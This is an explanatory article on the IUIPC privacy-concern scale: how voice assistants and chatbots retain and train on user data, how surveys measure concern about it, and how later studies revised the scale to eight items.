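# Privacy concerns about voice assistants and chatbots, as measured by the IUIPC scale

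## How voice assistants and chatbots gather personal data, and how surveys measure concern about it

The Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns scale (IUIPC) is a ten-item questionnaire that measures how much people worry about what companies do with their personal data. Naresh Malhotra, Sung Kim and James Agarwal published it in 2004 for use in research on online shopping. Researchers have since given all or part of it to users of voice assistants (software that people operate by speech, such as Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri) and chatbots (software that converses in text, such as ChatGPT). They mainly want to know whether worry about personal data keeps people from using these systems, but also whether worried users share less information with them.

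Both questions depend on what there is to worry about, so this section follows one voice assistant request and one chatbot request from the user to the company's servers, under the rules in force in late 2026.

### A spoken request

Suppose a woman asks an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, to remind her at eight to take her blood pressure tablets. The microphone is already on, and software on the device compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, usually "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device stores and sends no audio until it detects that pattern or someone presses a button. Then a light turns blue and the speaker streams audio to Amazon's servers, starting from a fraction of a second before the wake word.

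The device can mistake the name "Alex", or a voice on television, for its wake word. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe a second check on the company's servers, which have more computing power than the speaker and end the stream if they don't find the wake word. Consumer Reports' *How to Set Up a Smart Speaker for Privacy* cites researchers at Northeastern University who showed that smart speakers often start recording by mistake, though they tend to stop within seconds. Alexa also requires the wake word less often than it used to, because customers who join Alexa+, the generative AI version of the assistant, get a "Follow Up Mode" switched on that lets them make further requests without repeating the word.

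Amazon's servers transcribe the recording and use the text to set the reminder. Some high-end Echo models had a setting that kept all processing on the device, which let a few owners avoid the upload. Amazon withdrew that setting on 28 March 2025 (Reid, 2025, *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon*).

The user can choose how long Amazon keeps the recording, if she can find the setting. Amazon offers automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months but names no default period. Consumer Reports lists another option, "Until I Delete Them". She can also tell Amazon not to save recordings. Amazon then deletes the audio once it has processed the request, but keeps the transcript for 30 days after her last request in that conversation. With this setting, Alexa can no longer tell members of the household apart by voice. Even after she deletes a recording, Amazon may keep the reminder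 itself, a record of what Alexa did, and any model it has already trained on her data.

Amazon trains its machine learning models on customers' interactions, and people review what the company calls "an extremely small sample" of those interactions to check whether Alexa understood the request. Users can change a setting to keep their recordings out of this work. Justin Brookman, who directs privacy and technology policy at Consumer Reports, suspects that people might talk to a machine differently if they knew a human could hear them.

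Google's approach is similar, but its default is clearer. Google is gradually releasing Gemini for Home, its new assistant for home speakers. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, Google saves spoken queries to a user's account for 18 months by default if the user has turned on voice recognition and the Home History setting. While Home History is on, Google also uses the queries to train generative AI models.

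All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions, and American regulators have disputed one of them in court. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* (2023), announced a settlement over children's use of Alexa. The government's complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and that it told users they could delete recordings but sometimes failed to delete everything they asked it to. The Federal Trade Commission, which brought the case with the department, said the recordings gave Amazon a valuable database for training Alexa to understand children, whose speech differs from adults'. Amazon settled, so these remain allegations. The court order requires Amazon to delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent objects, and forbids it to misstate how it keeps and deletes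 voice data.

### A typed prompt

Later the same woman opens ChatGPT on a free account and types a question about whether the tablets could explain her dizziness. There is no wake word, so she can't send the question accidentally by talking near a loudspeaker. But she can write as much as she likes and attach a photograph of the prescription.

OpenAI stores the conversation on its own systems and those of its service providers. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps a chat on a personal account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules the chat for erasure within 30 days, unless it has already removed the chat's link to the user or must keep it for security or legal reasons. A "temporary chat" never enters the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

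Her question may also be used to train models. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* confirms that data sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. She can turn it off, but only for new conversations. A casual user could also easily miss an exception described in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If she clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even though she has opted out. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

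OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised staff and contractors to read chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use, which seems to include a question about dizziness and blood pressure tablets.

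If she had asked Google's Gemini app, the chat would have been deleted automatically. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, sets the default at 18 months, which users can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history. Switching off the "Keep activity" setting stops Google from training on future chats, unless the user sends feedback, and cuts storage to 72 hours. An earlier version of the notice, from May 2026, excluded audio recordings from service improvement by default, but both typed and spoken chats went into the saved activity on which Google trains.

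Voice assistants and their data rules change often enough to matter for the surveys. People who were surveyed about Alexa before March 2025 may have owned a speaker that could process their speech without uploading it. Other respondents answered questions about Google Assistant, which Google is now replacing on its speakers.

### From worry to a number

Researchers can't observe worry directly, so they ask people how strongly they agree with statements. For example, an invented item might be "It bothers me that this speaker keeps my recordings", answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Researchers use several such items because any single answer is noisy. One respondent might take "bothers" to mean mild irritation, another might take it to mean anger, and a third might answer in a hurry.

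The IUIPC groups related items into three subscales: collection (how much data companies take), control (having a say over it) and awareness (being told what happens to it). A ChatGPT user could score low on collection and high on control if she doesn't mind that OpenAI has her chats but resents that turning off the training setting does nothing about the old ones.

Behind the answers, researchers assume a latent variable, a quantity that nobody measures directly and that pushes all the answers up or down together. For each item they write

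answer = loading × concern + error

where the loading is the strength of the tie between item and latent variable. On a standardised scale, a loading of 0.8 means that concern accounts for 0.8 squared, or 64 percent, of the differences in people's answers to that item. The rest is error, or something else that the item happens to pick up.

Reliability is the consistency of the whole set of items. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic, depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r. In its standardised form, it equals k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). Three items with an average correlation of 0.5 yield an alpha of 0.75, just above the customary threshold of 0.70. Ten items of the same quality and average correlation yield 0.91, so a high alpha is partly due to the number of items.

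High reliability also doesn't establish validity, which is whether the scale measures what its makers intended. Answers to three near-identical questions about hackers would correlate strongly but wouldn't measure how people feel about Amazon. Low reliability makes correlations look weaker because it adds noise to the measurements. If the true correlation between concern and the intention to buy a speaker is −0.30, and the two scales have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80, the survey will on average find about −0.22. Structural equation modelling, the statistical method used in many of these studies, estimates the latent variables and the links between them together, partly to correct for this.

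Its main output is the path coefficient: the estimated link between two variables, with the others in the model held constant. Take an invented survey of 500 people who don't own a smart speaker. It measures how useful they expect one to be, how concerned they are about privacy, and their adoption intention, meaning their stated plan to start using one. The result is

intention = 0.50 × usefulness − 0.20 × concern + error

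with every variable in standard deviations. Of two people who expect the speaker to be equally useful, the one who is a standard deviation more concerned should score a fifth of a standard deviation lower on intention. If the standard deviation of intention is 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, that comes to 0.3 of a point. It is a real difference, and a small one next to usefulness.

The coefficient for the path from concern to intention depends on which other variables are in the model. Suppose it is −0.20, and the researchers then add perceived privacy risk, which is how likely a person thinks it is that disclosing data will lead to a loss. They find a path of 0.40 from concern to perceived risk and one of −0.30 from perceived risk to intention. The product of these, −0.12, is the part of the link that runs through perceived risk, and the direct path from concern to intention shrinks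 to −0.08. Respondents are as concerned as before, but a reader who looked only at the direct path would conclude that concern hardly matters. Two studies with identical respondents could therefore appear to disagree if only one included perceived risk.

With 2,000 respondents, even a coefficient of −0.05 will usually be statistically significant, although it explains only about 0.25% of the variation in intention. An arrow in the diagram also doesn't establish a cause. When people answer all the questions in one sitting, a negative coefficient could mean that concern put some of them off buying a speaker, or that some bought one and stopped worrying when nothing bad happened.

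### Models of adoption and disclosure

Most adoption surveys start from an existing model. The technology acceptance model (TAM), which Fred Davis published in 1989, explains people's intention to use a system by how useful and how easy to use they believe it will be. Ease of use also affects intention indirectly, since people tend to find an easy system more useful.

UTAUT2, the second version of the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, is related to TAM but has more predictors. Viswanath Venkatesh, James Thong and Xin Xu adapted the theory for consumers in 2012. Its seven predictors are: expected performance, expected effort, the opinion of people who matter to the user, practical support, enjoyment, value for money, and habit. Neither model includes privacy, so researchers who study it add privacy concern as an extra variable. Its coefficient then measures what concern adds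 after accounting for usefulness, enjoyment and the other predictors.

According to the privacy calculus theory, people weigh the benefits they expect against the privacy they would give up, and they adopt a system or disclose personal information to it when the benefits seem greater. Someone who is very worried about privacy can therefore use Alexa every day without inconsistency, if she values the reminders more than the privacy she loses. The theory's weakness is that it assumes people know something about what they are giving up, and few are likely to know about the 30-day transcripts or the thumbs-up exception.

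The privacy paradox is the observation that people who report high concern often share their data anyway. It is debatable whether this is a paradox. The privacy calculus explains some of it, and so does the difference between answering a general question about "companies" and deciding about a particular speaker at home. Counting the people who protect themselves doesn't settle the matter either. Reid puts the share of Echo users who had turned on local processing, before Amazon abolished it, at around 0.03 percent. Only some expensive models offered the setting, uploading was the default, and owners had to know there was an alternative, so the figure is poor evidence of how worried the other users were.

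### Three ways a study can relate to the IUIPC

Papers on voice assistants and chatbots often cite Malhotra, Kim and Agarwal for the IUIPC, their measure of privacy concern, but the survey questions used in these studies vary a good deal. *Full use* means that a study used the whole scale, either the ten original items or the eight that Thomas Groß later proposed keeping (IUIPC-8). *Borrowed items* means that it used only some items, such as those on collection. *Cited only* means that it cited the scale but used other questions, which the researchers wrote themselves or took from elsewhere.

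How a study uses the IUIPC limits what its results can support. If a study that borrows only the collection items finds no link between concern and ChatGPT use, control and awareness may still matter, because the study didn't measure them. A cited-only study may ask whether people fear that a smart speaker records their private conversations. That question may well predict the decision to buy a speaker better than a general statement about online companies would, because it is much more closely related to the purchase. Such a study can be good evidence that privacy worries deter buyers, but it can't show that the IUIPC detects those worries. Averaging its coefficient with one from a full-use study would mix answers to two different questions.

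Even studies that use the full IUIPC scale can word it differently, because researchers can replace "online companies" with "Alexa" or "ChatGPT" in every item. The edited scale fits the product better, but its scores are not directly comparable with scores from the original.

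## The IUIPC scale: its theory, its ten items and its causal model

In 2004, people gave personal data to online companies mostly by filling in web forms. In *Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC)*, Malhotra, Kim and Agarwal (2004) wanted to explain why shoppers held back. They saw consumers' lack of confidence in privacy as a major obstacle to online shopping, which then made up less than 1 percent of the world economy. One American report found that 94.5 percent of people, including some who never went online, claimed to be worried about privacy. Such a high figure does little to predict who will fill in a form, because it puts almost everybody in the same group. Malhotra and colleagues wanted a scale that distinguished kinds and degrees of concern, and a model that linked the scores to what people would do when a marketer asked for their data.

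### From company practices to fair treatment

The IUIPC draws on an older questionnaire, the Concern for Information Privacy scale (CFIP), which Jeff Smith and colleagues published in 1996. The CFIP has 15 items about how organisations treat the records they hold. Its four subscales are collection, errors, improper access (the wrong people can see the data) and unauthorised secondary use (a company gathers data for one purpose and uses them for another). Groß (2021) reports in *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users’ Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC)* that most of the IUIPC items are adapted from CFIP items.

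CFIP is about an organisation's duties. A typical item states that companies should do more to keep unauthorised people out of their databases, and a respondent can agree even if she has never dealt with the companies she has in mind. The IUIPC covers the consumer's side of the exchange. Malhotra and colleagues define privacy concern as "an individual's subjective views of fairness within the context of information ...". Under this definition, a company with flawless security can still cause concern. For example, customers may feel cheated if a shop never told them it was keeping their purchase records, even if those records are secure.

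Research on customer data had already considered fairness. *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust* started from the hypothesis that customers will disclose personal information, and let a company build profiles from it, when fair procedures protect them. Customers depend on strangers whom they can't supervise, so their trust has to come from the procedures rather than from knowing the people involved.

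Malhotra and colleagues based their account of fairness on social contract theory. In political philosophy, the theory justifies a government's authority by an agreement that its citizens would accept. Business ethicists apply it to smaller, mostly unwritten agreements, such as the one between a shop and its customer. The customer supplies data, the shop supplies something in return, and each acquires obligations to the other. Malhotra and colleagues quote earlier work that says such an agreement must rest on "informed consent, buttressed by rights of exit and voice".

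Each subscale corresponds to a part of this argument. Collection corresponds to the exchange, in which the consumer gives up some amount of data for what she gets back. Control corresponds to exit and voice, because a consumer who can correct her data, delete them or withdraw has a say in the agreement. Awareness corresponds to the word "informed", because a consumer can't consent to a practice she has never heard of.

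Suppose a bookshop's website offers a 5 percent discount to customers who state their household income. One customer thinks the discount is too small for the information, which is a complaint about collection. Another accepts the discount but finds that she can't remove the figure later, which is a complaint about control. A third objects only when she learns that the bookshop passes customers' incomes to a mortgage broker. Her complaint falls under awareness in the IUIPC and under secondary use in CFIP.

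The IUIPC follows less strictly from its theory than it appears to. A customer could reasonably think that the bookshop's side of the bargain includes keeping her data safe and accurate, but the IUIPC has no counterpart to CFIP's subscales on improper access and errors. Someone whose only fear is that hackers will steal her card number can't express that fear in any of its items.

### The ten items

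Respondents rate their agreement with every item from 1 to 7. Groß sorts the items into statements of belief, which express a principle, and statements of concern, which are meant to express a personal worry.

| Item | Content (paraphrased unless in quotation marks) | Type, according to Groß |
|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | Online privacy comes down to consumers' right to decide how companies collect, use and share their information | Belief |
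| Control 2 | "Consumer control of personal information lies at the heart of consumer privacy" | Belief |
| Control 3 | A marketing transaction invades privacy if the consumer loses control or has to accept less of it | Concern |
| Awareness 1 | Companies that seek information online should disclose how they collect, process and use it | Belief |
| Awareness 2 | A good online privacy policy makes its disclosures clear and easy to notice | Belief |
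| Awareness 3 | It is very important to the respondent to know how companies will use her information | Concern |
| Collection 1 | "It usually bothers me when online companies ask me for personal information" | Concern |
| Collection 2 | The respondent sometimes thinks twice before giving online companies such information | Concern |
| Collection 3 | It bothers the respondent to give information to so many online companies | Concern |
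| Collection 4 | The respondent is concerned that online companies collect too much information about her | Concern |

The distinction matters because people can firmly hold a principle without worrying about it. Someone may think that companies should disclose what they do with data, just as restaurants should display their hygiene ratings, but never read the disclosures or the ratings.

Groß is generous in counting Control 3 and Awareness 3 as statements of concern. Control 3 defines an invasion of privacy, and a respondent can accept the definition without fearing an invasion herself. Awareness 3 is more personal, but its phrase "very important to me" expresses a value. On a stricter reading, only the collection items are about worry, and the one about thinking twice describes a habit. The collection items are also the ones that overlap with CFIP, so the new fairness theory mainly contributed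 statements of principle.

Some evidence suggests that the principles predict behaviour less well. Pape, Ivan and colleagues (2020), in *Re-Evaluating Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns*, analysed the answers of 9,287 people in Japan who completed the IUIPC online in 2015 and rated their willingness to share personal information. Willingness correlated at −0.27 with collection, −0.19 with awareness and only −0.07 with control, so knowing how strongly people believed that control is the heart of privacy would hardly have helped to predict how willing they were to share their data.

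This order may not hold everywhere. Zeng, Lin and Armstrong (2020), in *Are all Internet Users’ Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC) Created Equal?*, surveyed 168 American students about disclosing information on social networks and found the weakest correlation for collection (−0.09, against −0.15 for control and −0.19 for awareness). But they had rewritten the collection items to be about friends instead of companies, and a sample of 168 is too small to rank correlations that close together.

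The items also concern lasting attitudes. The first collection item includes the word "usually", so respondents may average over years of filling in web forms. Groß therefore expects scores to change only slightly with short-term changes in how a person feels.

### How Malhotra and colleagues built the scale

Students in a marketing research class at a large university in the southeastern United States collected the data in two surveys, interviewing 742 people from nearby households individually and face to face. The respondents were well educated and fairly well off. Pape and colleagues note that 71 percent had at least a bachelor's degree and that the median income was $60,000. Groß found no explicit definition of the population sampled, so the averages are weak evidence about American internet users in general. The interviews may also have raised the reported level of concern, because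 people tend to give more respectable answers to an interviewer in person and caring about privacy is respectable.

Malhotra and colleagues used the first survey, of 293 people, to choose the items. They ran an exploratory factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, without fixing the groups in advance. They kept items that had a loading above 0.70 on their own group and below 0.40 on the others.

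The second survey, of 449 people, tested the grouping with confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, researchers specify which item belongs to which subscale, and software estimates how closely a model with only those links can reproduce the observed relationships between answers to the items. Respondents also considered a hypothetical request for either their shopping preferences or more sensitive information, their personal finances. Groß notes in a longer version, *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concern (IUIPC)* (2020), that 217 people had the shopping scenario and 232 had the financial one. Groß could not tell how the factor analysis allowed for this difference.

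The second survey produced these figures:

| Subscale | Mean (1 to 7) | Standard deviation | Composite reliability | Average variance extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 5.63 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Control | 5.67 | 1.06 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Awareness | 6.21 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Composite reliability has the same purpose as Cronbach's alpha, but researchers calculate it from the loadings. All three values are above the customary minimum of 0.70. Average variance extracted is the average squared loading, which is the share of the variation in answers that the subscale accounts for. For awareness that share is half, and the rest is error or specific to individual items.

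The awareness mean is a bigger problem because, at 6.21 on a scale that ends at 7, it is less than one standard deviation from the maximum, which leaves little room to distinguish worried respondents from very worried ones. The wording of the items probably explains much of this. Groß asks why a respondent would disagree with the item saying that companies should disclose their practices.

The model fitted the answers well by the standards that Malhotra and colleagues had adopted. Ten items have 55 variances and covariances among them. The model reproduces these from 23 estimated numbers, which leaves 32 degrees of freedom. Chi-square, a measure of the total mismatch, came to 73.19. For a perfect model it would be around 32, and Groß calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand surveys. Few models of human attitudes are perfect, however, and in large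 samples chi-square exposes even trivial faults. Researchers therefore also use the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which adjusts the excess for the degrees of freedom and the number of respondents:

RMSEA = √((73.19 − 32) / (32 × 448)) = 0.054

Malhotra and colleagues required a value below 0.06 and a comparative fit index above 0.95. The index, which measures how far the model improves on one in which no items are related, was 0.98.

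### A general concern above the three subscales

Malhotra and colleagues call the IUIPC a second-order construct, which means that it has two levels of latent variables. Collection, control and awareness are first-order variables: each one drives the answers to its own items. A general privacy concern sits above them and drives all three:

answer = item loading × subscale + error

subscale = subscale loading × general concern + remainder

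No item measures general concern directly. The software estimates it from the tendency of people who score high on one subscale to score high on the others.

In the second survey, collection correlated 0.66 with awareness and 0.53 with control, and awareness correlated 0.75 with control. If general concern is all that connects the subscales, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Solving the three equations gives loadings of roughly 0.68 for collection, 0.78 for control and 0.97 for awareness. The squares of these loadings show that general concern accounts for about 93 percent of the differences in awareness but only 47 percent of those in collection. Among these households, then, general privacy concern was almost the same as wanting companies to be open about their practices, and it was least closely tied to being bothered by requests for data.

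The good fit doesn't establish that a general concern exists. A model that omits it and lets the three subscales correlate would fit the data equally well, because it has three correlations where the second-order model has three loadings. Malhotra and colleagues' reason for preferring the second-order model has to come from theory, which treats all three subscales as judgements about the fairness of one exchange.

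Zeng and colleagues claim that collection's loading on general concern was not statistically significant in the original study. This is hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.53 and 0.66. Pape and colleagues also describe the original loadings as comparable to their own, which were large and significant for all three subscales. The discrepancy may arise because modelling software often fixes one loading to set the scale of measurement, and then gives no significance test for it.

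The second-order structure encourages researchers to report a single score, which can hide differences between respondents. A respondent who answers 7 to all six control and awareness items and 2 to the four collection items averages 5.0, the same as someone who answers 5 to everything. Yet she has strong principles about privacy and almost no worry about data collection.

### From concern to disclosure

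In the causal model, general concern influences a decision about data through trusting beliefs and risk beliefs. Trusting beliefs are a person's expectation that online companies will handle her information dependably. For example, respondents rated whether such companies keep customers' best interests in mind. Risk beliefs are also called perceived privacy risk. Respondents averaged 3.24 on the seven-point scale for trust, which is somewhat distrustful, and 4.56 for risk.

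Suppose a marketer asks a shopper for personal information. If she is generally concerned about privacy, the model predicts that she will trust online companies less and expect more harm from them. Her low trust further raises the harm she expects. Low trust and expected harm both make her less willing to provide the information.

Malhotra and colleagues found all of these links in the predicted direction. Pape and colleagues give several of the original path coefficients: 0.26 from concern to risk beliefs, −0.15 from trust to risk beliefs, and 0.23 from trust to the intention to give information. The path from concern to trust was negative, and so was the path from risk beliefs to intention, which Pape and colleagues class as large.

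The model has no direct path from concern to intention. If the model is right, a shopper who is very concerned about privacy in general should be just as willing to fill in the form as a less concerned neighbour who trusts online companies as much and expects as little harm. This is a strong assumption, and the Japanese data give reason to doubt it.

The model also includes the type of information requested. Compared with a request for shopping preferences, a request for financial details was associated with lower trust, higher risk beliefs and a lower intention to answer, beyond what those two beliefs accounted for. The evidence for causation is strongest for these links because the researchers varied the request themselves. They only measured people's concern, and did so in the same interview as the beliefs and intentions it is supposed to cause.

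According to Zeng and colleagues, the original model explained 25 percent of the variance in trusting beliefs, 50 percent in risk beliefs and 66 percent in intention. These figures are high for survey research, but privacy concern accounts for only part of them. Each predictor's share of the variance is its path coefficient multiplied by its correlation with the outcome. Because the model explains 50 percent of the variance in risk beliefs, no predictor's correlation with them can exceed √0.50, or 0.71. Concern and trust, with coefficients of 0.26 and −0.15, can therefore contribute at most (0.26 + 0.15) × 0.71, or 29 of the 50 percentage points. The rest must come from the type of information and from background variables such as internet experience, which Malhotra and colleagues also included.

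The full model, which includes beliefs and intentions, fitted less well than the ten items alone. Its RMSEA was 0.059 and its comparative fit index 0.95, both right at the limits. But the IUIPC explained more of the variation in people's willingness to deal with a company than CFIP did. Pape and colleagues cite a 2011 review by France Bélanger and Robert Crossler that found CFIP was still more widely used.

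The model's outcome is the intention to disclose information, not to adopt a product. Respondents read a hypothetical request and rated "the extent to which you would reveal the information through the Internet" on four pairs of opposites, without handing over any data or deciding whether to buy anything. A shopper can refuse to state her income and still order a book. Someone can likewise buy an Echo and never tell it anything private, although she has still put a microphone in her home. The original coefficients therefore can't predict how far concern will reduce sales of smart speakers. They are more relevant to what people type into ChatGPT, although users usually volunteer that information without a request from a marketer.

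### The same model in Japan and on social networks

Two studies retested the causal model with changes. Pape and colleagues surveyed people in Japan about their willingness to share information in general, for their own benefit and for a company's benefit, without specifying a scenario or type of information. Zeng and colleagues had students imagine that friends wanted them to post photographs, either of an afternoon picnic or of a nightclub at two in the morning. They measured willingness to post at least 14 days after measuring concern, so a passing mood is unlikely to have produced the links.

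| Path | Malhotra and colleagues: online companies, US | Pape and colleagues: sharing in general, Japan | Zeng and colleagues: social networks, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern to trust | Negative | −0.03 | Not significant |
| Concern to risk beliefs | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Trust to risk beliefs | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.12, not significant |
| Trust to willingness | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Risk beliefs to willingness | Negative, large | −0.16 | −0.13, not significant |
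| Variance explained in willingness | 66% | 16% | 13% |

In both new settings, concerned people still expected more harm and trusting people were still more willing to share, but the link from concern to trust nearly disappeared. An easy explanation for the students is that the people they had to trust were friends they had already chosen. The result is harder to explain in Japan, where the questions were about companies. Pape and colleagues consider cultural differences, the decade between the surveys and their own vaguer questions, but don't settle on any of them. At least in Japan, the fall in explained variance also partly reflects the survey's design, because without scenarios it couldn't distinguish a request for shopping preferences from one for financial details.

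The Japanese figures also let us check whether concern affects willingness to share only through the two beliefs. Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results gives a predicted correlation of about −0.09 between concern and willingness to share, but the actual correlation was −0.22. The model therefore misses more than half of the link, and some concerned people must have been reluctant for reasons other than distrust or fear of a loss. Social contract theory offers one such reason, which Malhotra and colleagues' own definition of concern would lead us to expect. A person can refuse a request because she thinks it unfair, even if she is confident that no harm would come of it.

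## Tests of the scale's validity and its fit to conversational systems

Since Malhotra and colleagues published the IUIPC, other researchers have tested its validity and reliability on American students and on Japanese and British internet users. They disagree about two of its ten items.

### Early doubts

In *Empirically assessing the continued applicability of the IUIPC construct*, Sipior, Ward and Connolly (2013) retested the scale, partly because attitudes to privacy may change over time. They surveyed 63 American students and concluded that they could not confirm the IUIPC as a measure of privacy concern. According to Pape and colleagues, however, the students' answers supported the subscales and most of the causal model, and only the links from general concern to trust and to risk beliefs were missing. A sample of 63 has about a two in three chance of detecting a true correlation of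 0.30, so failing to find a link is weak evidence that none exists.

*Measuring Inherent Privacy Concern and Desire for Privacy* (Morton, 2013) reports a pilot study for a questionnaire on dispositional privacy concern, the general worry that a person carries from one situation to the next. As part of the pilot, Morton ran an exploratory factor analysis of 353 people's answers to the IUIPC. The third awareness item, on whether it is "very important to me" to know how companies will use the information, was associated with control as well as awareness. Morton dropped it, along with the third control item, which defines an invasion of privacy as a loss of control in a marketing transaction.

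### Groß's factor analyses

Groß later dropped the same two items based on different data. He recruited three samples through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research: an auxiliary sample from an earlier study, a main sample, and a validation sample that he set aside until he had chosen a final model. He intended the main and validation samples to match the British population by age and gender, but both contained too few older people.

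The samples in the preprint of Groß's paper add up to 1,017 people (205, 379 and 433), but the total in the published paper's abstract is 1,031. The larger total probably includes the 14 people he removed from the auxiliary sample for failing attention checks. He also removed people with very unusual combinations of answers, which left 370 in the main sample and 419 in the validation sample.

Groß first checked whether the scale has three parts by comparing a model in which one latent variable drives all ten items with models that have two and three. The RMSEA, which measures misfit, fell from 0.19 to 0.13 to 0.11, so the model with three subscales fit best. But 0.11 is still a poor fit, and the ten items did not meet the standards that Malhotra and colleagues had set (an RMSEA below 0.06 and a comparative fit index above 0.95).

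One possible explanation for the failure was the statistical method. The usual method assumes that answers are continuous and follow a bell curve, whereas IUIPC answers are whole numbers bunched near the top of the scale. Sung Kim told Groß that the original team had not checked the distribution and had relied on the method to tolerate departures from a bell curve. Groß therefore repeated the analysis with two methods better suited to such data, but the ten items failed under all three methods.

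The third control item and the third awareness item caused the problem. Their loadings were 0.41 and 0.44, so the subscales accounted for only 17 and 20 percent of the differences in people's answers to them. Groß wanted at least 50 percent. These two items lowered the composite reliability of control and awareness to 0.66 each, below the customary minimum of 0.70, while collection reached 0.91.

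Removing both items produces the IUIPC-8. Reliability rises to 0.72 for control and 0.78 for awareness, and the model fits better:

| Measure of fit | IUIPC-10, main sample | IUIPC-8, main sample | IUIPC-10, validation sample | IUIPC-8, validation sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
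| Typical error in the predicted correlations (SRMR; lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The improvement in the main sample is weak evidence by itself. Removing the two worst items from a questionnaire will improve its fit in the data used to identify them, and a model of eight items has to reproduce only 28 correlations, compared with 45 for ten items. The RMSEA of 0.07 is also still above the original limit. The IUIPC-8 passed even the chi-square test in the validation sample, which is much better evidence because Groß had not used that sample to choose the items.

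In a later chapter, *Towards Valid and Reliable Privacy Concern Scales* (2023), Groß analysed the same two British samples with another method for ordered answers and again found that eight items fitted better than ten. He warns that this is an illustration, not an independent validation. The short and long scales rank people in much the same way, with overall scores correlating at 0.96.

### Why the two items failed

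Groß blames the wording of both items, which are double-barrelled, meaning that each combines two statements. The control item refers to control that is "lost or unwillingly reduced", and the awareness item refers to being "aware and knowledgeable". A respondent who agrees with only half of an item doesn't know what to answer. Groß also calls the control item leading, because it prompts people to think about marketing transactions.

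Confusing wording can't be the whole explanation. Few people can be knowledgeable about something without being aware of it, so the two halves of the awareness item rarely conflict. Confusing wording should also add noise, which would weaken an item's correlations with all other items. But in Groß's main sample, the awareness item correlated at only 0.32 and 0.31 with the other two awareness items, and at 0.47 with the collection item about companies gathering too much. The control item also correlated at least as strongly with most of the collection items as with its own subscale.

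Groß's distinction between statements of belief and statements of concern provides a better explanation. The two failed items are the only ones outside the collection subscale that he classes as statements of concern. People who worry about their data seem to agree with these two items for the same reason they agree with the collection items, whatever they think about the principle of control.

If this is right, removing the items has a drawback that fit statistics don't measure. The control and awareness subscales of the IUIPC-8 consist entirely of statements of principle, which leaves only the collection items to measure worry.

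In the Japanese survey, by contrast, Pape and colleagues found loadings of 0.84 for the third control item and 0.91 for the third awareness item, and they judged the whole scale reliable and valid. Some of the contrast with Britain comes from their method, partial least squares, which relates each item to a weighted total of its subscale. Because the total includes the item itself, even a poor item gets a respectable loading. In Groß's main sample, relating the two items to simple totals would give them about 0.67 and 0.70 instead of 0.41 and 0.44.

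The rest of the difference is real, since the Japanese alpha of 0.91 for awareness implies an average correlation of 0.76 between its items, against 0.42 in Groß's main sample. Japanese respondents averaged about 4.7 on awareness and the British 6.5, so the Japanese answers had more room to vary together. Some Japanese respondents may also have given the same answer to every item, which makes a scale look consistent when none of its items is reversed.

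Even so, in Japan the third control item and the third awareness item were also more closely related to the collection subscale than the other items in their own subscales were. The third control item correlated with collection at 0.51, compared with 0.32 and 0.44 for the other control items. These overlaps were too small to undermine the subscales, so researchers in Japan have less reason to drop the two items than researchers in Britain.

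### How to turn answers into a score

Suppose someone answers 6 and 6 to the control items of the IUIPC-8, 7 and 7 to the awareness items, and 3, 4, 3 and 4 to the collection items. The average of the eight answers is 5.0. Averaging each subscale first (6, 7 and 3.5) and then averaging those three numbers gives 5.5. Collection has half the items, so it gets half the weight in the first calculation, but it gets only a third in the second because the three subscales count equally.

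The choice can change who counts as more concerned. A second person answers 5 to both control items, 6 to both awareness items and 5 to all four collection items. Her score is 5.25 if the researcher averages items, which is higher than the first person's, and 5.33 if the researcher averages subscales, which is lower.

Groß recommends averaging by subscale. With the ten-item scale, a plain average of all the items correlated at 0.74 with the general concern that his factor model estimated. Averaging by subscale raised this to 0.79, and weighting the items by their loadings raised it to 0.89. The two unweighted averages correlated almost perfectly with each other, so they rank most people alike. The choice between them matters more when comparing papers, because a half-point difference between Alexa owners in one study and ChatGPT users in another could come entirely from how the studies averaged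 the items.

A deeper problem with choosing the score that best matches general concern is that such a score mostly measures how firmly people believe that companies should be open about their practices. On the IUIPC-8, general concern accounted for 74 percent of the differences in awareness in Groß's main sample but only 9 percent of those in collection, compared with about 47 percent for collection in the original American survey. Yet in Japan, collection was the best of the three subscales at predicting whether people would share their data.

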